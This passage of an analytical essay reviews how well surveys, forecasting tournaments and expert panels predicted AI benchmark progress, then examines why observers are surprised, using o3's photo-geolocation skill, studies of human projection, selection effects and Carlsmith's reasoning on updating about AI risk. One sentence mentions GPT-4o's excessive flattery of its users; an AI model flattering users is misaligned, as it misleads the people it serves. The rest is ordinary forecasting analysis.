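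The outcome also depended on the question's rules, which did not allow models to use a calculator or run code. Soon after the deadline, researchers reported that GPT-4 with a code interpreter scored 84.3%, well above the range the Metaculus crowd thought likely. Another method would have raised the record by about 10 points, but it used training data that the rules excluded.

### Surveys of AI researchers

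In 2016, the research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would reach various milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) argues that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular, and that AI experts could use similar regularities. It acknowledges that individual breakthroughs are hard to foresee and that political experts had predicted less accurately than crude extrapolation. Respondents expected many of the milestones within ten years, so their answers could later be compared with what happened.

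| Survey | Earlier than forecast | Later than forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Language, including programming | Games and robotics |
| Mid-2022 | Essays for a school history class; factual questions that anyone could look up | None mentioned by Planned Obsolescence |

Planned Obsolescence judges the 2016 forecasts reasonably well calibrated overall. Progress came sooner than forecast in some fields and later in others, so the respondents seem to have been roughly right about the pace of AI as a whole but wrong about which fields would progress fastest. Knowing the general trend would not have corrected this mistake, because they needed to know that language would improve faster than robotics.

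The forecasts in the 2022 survey were worse. Respondents answered after the MATH and MMLU results had come out, but they still thought the language milestones in the table were years away. ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached them within months. These milestones all concern language, so they alone can't show whether respondents underestimated AI in general or only language models. The second is more likely, because language milestones in the 2016 survey also came early.

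### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. It had 169 participants, some subject experts and others superforecasters, meaning generalists with strong forecasting records. They made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another where they disagreed. The outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions are now known. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

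| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad result has a surprisal of 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts. The QuALITY result surprised the experts only mildly, at 1.2 bits.

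Four outcomes that the superforecasters considered unlikely are stronger evidence of a forecasting error than one would be. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening. If the same error lay behind all four forecasts, that chance could have been as high as the chance of the least likely outcome, about 1 in 43. A shared error is much more plausible, so the superforecasters probably underestimated the pace of AI in general, or at least of language models, since all four tasks use text and two are mathematical.

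Their forecasts of spending support this. Planned Obsolescence reports that both the experts and the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million, while the post's author expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025. The experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters. More computing power improves results on many tasks at once, so a forecaster who underestimates computing power will underestimate most of those results.

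The participants overestimated progress on climate technology, so they weren't simply cautious about new technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

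Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did not beat a program that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but FRI found no evidence that the median beat the program that extended the trend.

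### A survey for 2025

The AI Digest, a site about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Respondents expected unusually fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

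Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasters' median forecasts with the outcomes. The last column gives the difference between the two on the logistic scale, which is positive where the outcome was higher than the forecast.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Not a percentage |
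| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.5 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.0 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.6 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 |

The four errors in the last column average +0.3 units, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The standard error of that average is about 0.3, so the true average could easily be zero. The respondents predicted the general pace of progress well, but were less accurate about how much progress each task would see.

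Forecasters' stated reasons also suggest that their errors had separate causes. Many expected developers to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. They misjudged what companies would report rather than what models could do. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents argued that developers optimised heavily for the benchmark and that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound and is slightly puzzled that scores fell short of the forecasts. On OSWorld, some overestimated how much visual skill the tasks required. The benchmark's maintainers also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the final score doesn't measure quite what people had forecast.

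The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, up from the previous record of 2%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median of those made after it was about 10% too high, so the combined forecast was close to the result.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark results than those who expected it later, but their forecasts were not significantly more or less accurate. If most of the errors in the survey had come from misjudging the general pace of AI progress, one group should have been clearly more accurate than the other.

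Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the result, with an average of 81%. That is very good calibration, though it is based on only five outcomes, and fewer than half of the respondents to each question gave a usable range.

Forecasts of AI's effects were worse, and they erred in both directions. The respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure explains some of the gap. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium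 to high, and it did.

The AI Digest has opened a similar survey for 2026, but the year has to end before anyone can score it.

### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make monthly forecasts for FRI. FRI also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. The early results look more like those of the 2022 tournament than those of the AI Digest survey.

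#### Hard programming problems

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. However, a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

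However, the test is very small. A reader pointed out under the post that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. By this count, GPT-5.2 extended what AI could do by two problems, a smaller step than the rise in the record from one to five suggests.

Luck may also have contributed. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5% of the time, and a record is the best of many attempts by different models. But luck is a poor explanation for the later rise in the best score. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems on a test of this size. The writer Benjamin Todd is on the panel and had forecast 23% for the end of 2026.

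#### Time horizons

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five. The longest horizon at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos with a horizon of 3.1 hours, already above the public's median forecast and close to the other two.

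The experts' figure implies a little under 1.2 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every seven months. METR had found roughly that rate over the longer period since 2019. At the recent rate implied by the ECI, one doubling every 4.3 months, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would become about 5.8 hours by the end of December. The experts therefore seem to have misjudged the general trend by relying on an old, slower version of it. (One new model doubled the record at a stroke, so chance in the timing of releases also contributed.)

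They expected the trend to slow further. The median date for reaching a horizon of 8 hours was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, so an expert who gave the median answer to both questions would expect each doubling after 2026 to take between two and a half and three and a quarter years.

#### Mathematics

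Todd describes the same mistake in his own forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the new trend. He also says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

After joining the panel in August 2025, he forecast FrontierMath scores of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

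More than six months before Todd made his forecast, the AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, so the result was possible to predict. The groups differed mainly in how fast they thought AI was improving, and people who already believed in rapid progress were nearly right about this benchmark.

The largest miss was on unsolved math problems. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd himself estimated a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Mathematicians have not yet validated the solution, which may take several years, but Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems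 by October.

Forecasters underestimated AI's results on MATH, FrontierMath, the olympiad and unsolved problems, but these four errors are not independent evidence that they underestimated general progress. Someone who underestimated only how quickly AI would learn mathematics would have made all four. Developers also train heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check the answers. The errors on time horizons and revenue are better evidence of a general misjudgement, although METR's time-horizon tasks are mostly software. The panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

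### Results that came later than forecast

Other records suggest that forecasters expected too much progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviews 111 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, 69 of which had clear outcomes by June 2023. It cites an earlier analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI, published in July 2021, which found weak evidence that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred. Shortly after that analysis, the Hypermind forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH, and correcting for the earlier bias would have made their forecasts even less accurate.

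*2025 in AI predictions* collects public statements about 2025 that people made from 2023 to 2025. Most of the statements overestimated AI. This seems to contradict the surveys, but the collection and the surveys cover different groups of people. People who expect little to happen next year seldom make notable public predictions about it, so the collection contains mostly optimists, whereas FRI chose its panel first and then asked every member the same questions.

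In Todd's comparison, company leaders were the main group to expect too much, though not by a large margin. He suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. By Todd's account, AI has moved at 70% to 90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low, however. It put the largest company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

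Even one person's forecasts for the same year can be met on one task and missed on another. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews milestones of varying difficulty that its author had set, as they stood in the middle of the year. AI systems had solved the hardest problem in the 2026 olympiad, after all of them had failed on the hardest one in 2025, and several had achieved perfect scores. But no system had turned a one-paragraph request into an original text adventure with ten hours of play as good as the author's favourite. One difference is that a program can check a proof more easily than it can check whether a game is enjoyable.

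Whether a forecast came true can depend on the comparison used to judge it. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger recall a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it within one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) supports Cowen's forecast, based on the institute's own forecasting test. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the human results come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving.

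### Which questions people ask

Forecasts for new, difficult benchmarks can be too low by much more than they can be too high. When the MATH contest began, the record score was 6.9%, and a record score cannot go down. The forecast of 12.7% could therefore have been at most about 6 percentage points too high, but it could have been 87 points too low. Contest organisers like such benchmarks because they leave room for progress. If organisers mostly ask about tests that today's models fail, nearly all the large misses will be underestimates, even for forecasters with no bias.

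Asking forecasters to predict the best score by any system has a similar effect. They have to allow for every developer, prompt and set of tools, and one team's success is enough to raise the record. For example, Minerva raised the record on MATH when nearly every earlier attempt would have supported a low forecast.

Survey designers also tend to ask about what already interests them. About half of the AI Digest survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research because its designers wanted to track whether AI might soon automate that work. FRI asked about hard programming problems for the same reason. The 2016 survey covered a wider range of tasks, from games to robotics, and had the clearest mix of results that came earlier and later than forecast.

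None of these forecasts were about identifying where a photograph was taken, and a forecaster who predicted MATH or SWE-bench Verified results well had no particular reason to think of that task.

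## Why observers are surprised even when their general forecast is sound

People with a sound view of AI progress can still be surprised because they didn't think of a task, or because they judge how hard it is for a machine by how hard it is for a person. The wording of a request can also hide a skill, and unusual results attract more attention than ordinary ones.

### Judging machines by what people find hard

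Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call the first of these habits human projection. They tested it with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong, based on about 41 answers per problem. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems. It failed on about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so human difficulty did not predict which ones it would solve.

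Next, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and another 222 estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had. Everyone attempted each problem before estimating, and accurate estimates earned a small bonus.

| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems | Change per 10 points of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates for a random person | 85% | 30% | −6.7 points |
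| Estimates for ChatGPT | 90% | 65% | −3.2 points |
| ChatGPT's actual results | About 80% | About 80% | About zero |

People overestimated ChatGPT on problems that humans found easy and underestimated it on those they found hard. Locating a photograph of an empty plain is very hard for nearly everyone, so the same habit would make people underestimate o3 at it.

Dreyfuss and Raux describe the error with a simple formula:

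perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for AI,

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection). Suppose a task has a difficulty of 8 for people and 4 for AI, and λ is 0.5. An observer will put its difficulty at 6. As in the earlier example of a misjudged difficulty, that is enough to make someone expect 12% from a model that actually scores 50%, without any mistake about general capability.

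People may project human difficulty onto AI more fully than the table suggests. The estimates for ChatGPT changed only half as much with difficulty as the estimates for people, which might suggest that λ is about a half, but the respondents also thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics in general. Among the tenth of respondents who were most optimistic about people, Dreyfuss and Raux found that the estimates for people changed by 3.5 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

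Projection also affects what people learn from a result. Respondents saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem, then revised their estimate for another. Success on the hardest problems raised their estimates about 13 percentage points more than success on the easiest. Failure on easy problems lowered estimates about 5 points more than failure on hard ones. Someone who has watched a chatbot miscount the letters in "strawberry" will therefore tend to expect less of it on harder tasks, even though it might do well on them.

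Experience did not fully correct this. In another experiment, people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

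Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar reaction outside the laboratory, with a chatbot that gives advice to parents. They showed parents some of its useless answers, then let them choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to articles. Of the parents who saw answers on a related subject, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw errors no person would make, even though other parents had rated the two kinds of answer equally useless.

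### How far people generalise

A maths problem and a photograph have little in common, and people may not draw any conclusion about one from the other. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this with a much wider range of questions. They asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a second question and asked them to reconsider their estimate.

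The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used it to choose later questions. They collected 18,972 responses.

People generalised in fairly consistent ways, enough that BERT could usually predict which pairs would lead to a revision. It scored 0.81, where guessing scores 0.5. A program given only whether the model's answer was right scored 0.60. Mistakes had more influence than successes. The chance of revision that BERT predicted averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

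People's generalisations could be badly wrong even between questions that looked nearly identical. Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly identified the position one footballer was playing after a series of swaps. Respondents took this as a sign that it could answer a very similar question about another player, but it couldn't.

Vafa and colleagues found that a more capable model can give people worse results, because people trust it with questions it gets wrong. They scored eight models by how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. GPT-4 did best when right and wrong answers counted equally, with 0.569 against 0.528 for GPT-3.5. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, below the much weaker Alpaca at 0.392.

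That second difference is tiny. With the penalty so heavy, the score depends almost entirely on how much people trust a model on questions it gets wrong. The figures imply that this trust averages just over 60% for both models and is only one or two percentage points higher for GPT-4. The expectations also came from BERT's imitation of the survey respondents, and the comparison used a sample of 500 pairs. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people overtrust all these models than that they overtrust GPT-4 most.

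For a skill like geolocation, it matters more that people don't generalise from one task to another. Somebody who had watched o3 solve mathematics problems would probably not have changed their expectations of how well it could locate photographs. People can know that general capability has risen and still expect no improvement on an unrelated task.

### Evidence from newer models

Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier. Vafa and colleagues expect people's generalisations to change as they get to know AI better, so the exact numbers may be out of date. Research on later models has mostly examined whether a task's difficulty for humans is still a poor guide to model performance.

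How hard people find a question is sometimes a good guide to how hard models will find it. *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty* (2017) reports that neural networks did better on questions that people found easy, and learned those questions sooner. But *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that human measures of difficulty did not correlate with difficulty estimated from language models' results. The group of questions hardest for models included some of the easiest for people.

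Results on abstract patterns were more mixed. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) compares models with 25 people on eight kinds of sequence. The same kind was hardest for both. Across the eight kinds, two models' accuracy correlated with people's at about 0.7, but the most accurate model's correlated at only 0.27. With eight data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so these figures can't show whether the models really differ.

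People may also be wrong about which abilities go together. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) finds, across more than 80 models and 37 benchmarks, that some abilities that seem related in people are unrelated in models. Researchers can make the same mistake as the public. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the example of a model that can define a metaphor but can't reliably recognise one in a text. A person who could define a metaphor would find it easy to recognise one.

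Language models also misjudge what humans find difficult. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested how well they predict which questions students find hard. GPT-5's rankings correlated with the students' actual difficulty at 0.34, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models agreed with one another more than with the students. A language model's answer about which tasks are hard may therefore be a poor guide to human difficulty, and these results don't show that it is a good guide to difficulty for AI.

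People sometimes overestimate AI. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants expected AI assistance to shorten their tasks by 68.5 seconds on average. They accurately predicted their times without AI but took almost a minute longer with it than they had predicted, so it saved them only about ten seconds. Because projection should produce errors in both directions, it cannot by itself explain why the famous surprises are mostly successes.

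### Tasks that nobody thinks to list

Vafa and colleagues point out that language models can do more tasks than anyone can list, and that making a benchmark for each would be infeasible. Their 79 tasks came from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, which contain only text, so none involved photographs.

Suppose people might care about 1,000 tasks, and a forecaster has time to consider 50. If the choice of tasks is unrelated to where the surprises will come, the largest surprise has a 5% chance of being among those 50. Better forecasting methods would improve the predictions for the 50 tasks but do nothing for the other 950.

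Goedecke asks a good question about what other abilities people have missed, but bases it on the mistaken idea that o3's skill at locating photographs stayed obscure for two weeks. Users found it almost at once. BGR's *ChatGPT can now guess where a photo was taken* (2025) described a viral trend the day after the release, and a day later PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) reported on photographs the site had tried itself. Piper's beach photograph later made the skill more famous.

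One of the visual examples in OpenAI's announcement seems to have started the craze for using ChatGPT to guess where photos were taken, according to Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos*. The announcement did not mention geolocation, so users apparently saw a demonstration of one ability and quickly tried another.

The delay before o3 was longer. Manual do Usuário also cites TechCrunch's observation that o3 was not much better at the task than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. A similar level of skill had therefore been available for eleven months without causing a craze. Some people knew about it, including the team that tested GPT-4o on GeoGuessr in 2024.

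Specialists had long known about the task. Bellingcat tested chatbots on it in 2023, and a forum user pointed out in the spring of 2025 that machine-learning researchers had used it as a benchmark since 2008. The user argued that people pay too much attention to what chatbots can do and too little to what other AI systems can already do. On this account, a forecaster only needed to look through old computer-vision benchmarks and ask which of them a general model might soon do well.

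### Requests that hide or reveal a skill

Even for a task on the list, a test can miss an ability the model has. Romero (2025), in *OpenAI o3's GeoGuessr Skills Reveal Something Deeply Unsettling About AI*, quotes the blogger Gwern Branwen: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence." Sampling here means collecting a model's answers. One correct answer to a hard question is good evidence of knowledge (lucky guesses aside), but a wrong answer may only mean the question was badly worded.

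In the forum test with five landscape photographs, a small change in wording seemed to affect whether o3 tried to name the place. It sometimes tried after "This picture was taken" but never after "Here is a picture". Its response differed for only three photographs, which could be chance, because three changes would all go in the same direction about one time in four if the wording made no difference. A larger follow-up tested o4-mini with seven messages on each of five photographs, five times each. "This picture was taken" again produced the most attempts to name the place, and "Here is a picture" tied for the fewest.

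One of the original trials used a photograph of a storm over a suburb. In its visible reasoning, o3 wrote that Santa Clarita, California, was a possible location, then that the user hadn't asked for one. Its reply described only the weather, so a user who read just the reply would have learned nothing about o3's ability to recognise places.

Training for privacy may have hidden the skill further. o4-mini rarely named a location for the suburb, but the user who ran the trials reports that all three of its attempts were exactly right. On the ChatGPT website, the model's reasoning about this photograph often included a reminder not to provide identifying information. The user guessed that OpenAI had trained it not to alarm people by identifying locations.

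These trials measured whether a model tried to name the place, not how accurate it was. Goedecke's test measured accuracy when the model already knew the task, and Piper's long prompt did not improve it. The prompt increased o3's thinking time by only about a second on average. Together, the tests suggest that a few words can determine whether a model attempts geolocation, but that adding a thousand more may not improve its guesses much. These are small tests of one skill, so the same may not hold elsewhere.

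The tools and limits a model is given can affect its accuracy more than the wording of the prompt. Better tools nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result on SWE-bench Verified, and a higher step limit alone raised GPT-5.5's score in the GeoGuessr finals rounds. A forecaster could predict general capability perfectly and still be surprised by either increase.

Hidden skills are also easier for a crowd to find than for a small team. Suppose that one request in 100,000 happens to reveal a particular skill. A team that makes 1,000 varied requests has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but after a million requests from the public, somebody is almost certain to have seen it. That could explain how users found o3's skill within a day of its release even if OpenAI's own testers had missed it. (Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they had.)

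### Attention to the extremes

People hear about results because they are unusual, which makes large surprises common even if every forecast is sound. Suppose the task residuals are independent and follow a normal distribution. The chance that a given task lies more than three standard deviations above the trend is 0.135%. Among N tasks, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99865^N,

which comes to about 74% for 1,000 tasks and 24% for 200.

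A residual that large would be easy to notice. The earlier example based on Zhu's simple average implies a typical error of about 9.5 percentage points. Three times that is about 28 points, so a model expected to score 50% would score 78%.

But residuals are not independent, because a change such as better image training can raise scores on many visual tasks at once. The table shows the chance of at least one residual above three standard deviations, assuming the same correlation between every pair of tasks.

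| Correlation between residuals | 1,000 tasks | 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Correlation lowers the chance of at least one extreme result but does not change the expected number, which is 1.35 in every row for 1,000 tasks. The extreme results are concentrated in fewer models. At a correlation of 0.5, most models would produce none, and those that produced any would average about eight.

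In practice, residuals are probably highly correlated within families of related tasks and weakly correlated between them. If 1,000 tasks formed 200 groups of five, and residuals within each group were identical, the chance would be 24%, the same as for 200 independent tasks.

Assuming a normal distribution may also make extreme results look rarer than they are, as Grok 4.3's result in Zhu's data suggested. Under a moderately heavier-tailed distribution with the same standard deviation (Student's t with five degrees of freedom), 0.59% of tasks would fall that far above the trend, and the chance of at least one such result among 200 independent tasks would rise from 24% to 69%.

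People also choose which attempts at the same task to share. On Goedecke's photographs, o3 with the plain prompt placed 29% within 25 km and missed by more than 220 km on a quarter. Someone who tried three such photographs would have a 64% chance of at least one hit within 25 km, and would be more likely to post the hit than the misses, which are less interesting. Thousands of people trying the model at once could produce hundreds of amazing examples without faking any.

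Attention also moves on quickly. Goedecke recalls that geolocation was the main topic for only about a week, until people started discussing GPT-4o's excessive flattery of its users. He suggests this is one reason nobody properly tested Piper's prompt at the time.

### Hindsight

Once people know a result, they tend to think they could have predicted it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it makes later accounts of a surprise unreliable. Suppose someone would have given o3's success a 10% chance beforehand but later remembers thinking it was 40% likely. The result had a surprisal of 3.3 bits for that person, but the remembered probability implies only 1.3 bits.

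In the comments under Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, one reader summed up the news as computers being better than people at remembering and sifting through huge amounts of data. Another replied that any advance in computing could be dismissed as expected in the same way. The first reader may have expected the result all along, but there is no way to tell from the comment.

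Hindsight also affects which tasks we think a forecaster should have considered. Geolocation now looks like an obvious candidate under Kang's rule about easily checked tasks. Many other tasks looked just as promising in early 2025 but produced no famous result, so nobody has a reason to remember them. A fair test of the rule would have to include them.

### Does selection explain too much?

According to the selection argument, some task was always going to look astonishing, so almost any astonishing result seems to support the argument. Ganguli and colleagues' broad forecast had the same weakness.

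However, the argument does rule out some results once it is stated with numbers. Among 1,000 independent tasks with normal residuals, the chance of at least one result four standard deviations above the trend is only 3%, and for five standard deviations it is 0.03%. Extreme failures should also be as common as extreme successes. People do share failures, such as the miscounted letters in "strawberry", but nobody has collected both kinds in a way that allows a fair count.

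o3 also did well on a new set of photographs, Goedecke's, a year later. It should have done much worse on them if its reputation had rested on a few lucky guesses. So selection may explain why people saw o3's best guesses first, but not why its other guesses were good.

It also fails to explain why o3 in particular became famous. Rivals did as well or better in the public rankings, so o3 was not an extreme case among models of its generation. The gap between its results and what most people expected was extreme. That gap depends on expectations as well as on the model, so the calculation for task residuals does not apply to it directly.

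To test the selection argument fairly, forecasters would list tasks and predicted scores before a model's release. If the list had 200 unrelated tasks and forecast errors were normally distributed, an average of 0.27 results per release would be more than three standard deviations above the trend. Three or more such results would occur by chance in only about one in 370 releases.

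## How far to update on a trend and on a single striking result

How much a forecaster should update on a striking result depends on what they expected beforehand, and probability theory limits how far their beliefs can move. For example, a forecaster who already expects the next AI model to astonish people at one task or another learns little when it does.

### Believing now what you expect to believe later

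The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sets out the basic rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. Then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | no E) × P(no E),

where P(H | E) is the probability of H once E has turned up. The right-hand side is the average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is. A forecaster's present belief must therefore equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold later.

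If observing some evidence would make a hypothesis more probable, then not observing it must make the hypothesis less probable. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who complained in 1631 that witch-hunters treated a wicked life as proof of guilt and a virtuous life as proof too, since witches pretend to be good. An accuser who reasons consistently can't become more suspicious in both cases.

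The rule also limits the size of an update. The last term can't be negative, so P(H | E) can't exceed P(H) / P(E). Someone who gives a hypothesis a 30% chance and the evidence an 80% chance of appearing can raise the hypothesis to at most 37.5% when the evidence appears.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this reasoning to AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had noticed that people often became much more worried about an AI catastrophe when they tried a new model, and he doubted that this made sense for people who had expected AI to improve. In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then years away, will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate before GPT-6 arrives should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%.

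But GPT-6 is still an abstraction to this person, who may guess that seeing it would raise their estimate only to 20%. That puts their estimate today at 18%. If the model then arrives as expected and they jump to 50%, they have made a mistake that somebody could exploit. Before the release, they would agree to a sale that goes ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart, in which they get $30 for a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 in that case, but when the time comes they will value it at $50.

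Carlsmith infers from the rule that nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-x chance that their probability will later grow x-fold. For example, a forecaster at 5% can't think there is a 60% chance of later being at 10%, because those cases alone would bring the average to 6%. He thinks he broke this limit himself. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and he more than doubled that estimate soon afterwards.

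The direction of a change in your estimate can still be predictable. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which you are in a boat and 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there isn't one, a sign a mile downstream will tell you so. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. Your expected estimate is still 8%, because there is a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your estimate will drop to zero.

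Forecasts that something will happen by a deadline usually drift down as time passes without it. If an event has a 50% chance of happening within a year, and the same chance each month as long as it hasn't happened yet, the forecast should fall to about 29% after six months without it. Lowering the figure a little every month is therefore not a sign that a forecaster is slow to react.

The limit P(H) / P(E) also applies to Scott Alexander's reaction to o3. He took its geolocation as his first real evidence that a superintelligence might do things that people consider impossible. If he had given this idea a 30% probability beforehand, and thought it 80% likely that some model would soon do something equally astonishing, he could raise his probability to at most 37.5%. If the evidence was more specifically that a model would recognise a pile of rocks in Nepal, he might have given that 2%, and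 the formula would allow almost any increase.

The right description of the evidence depends on whether other feats would have impressed him as much. If identifying birdsong or dating old furniture would have impressed him equally, he learned mostly that some impressive feat occurred, which he could have expected.

### Objections to predictable updating

Carlsmith raises several objections himself. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that they will think a crash much more likely once on board, but they shouldn't adopt that estimate now. The rule applies only to someone who trusts their later judgement. Carlsmith generally trusts his, because his later self will have more information, but he adds that he must then also trust a later self who turns out to be less worried.

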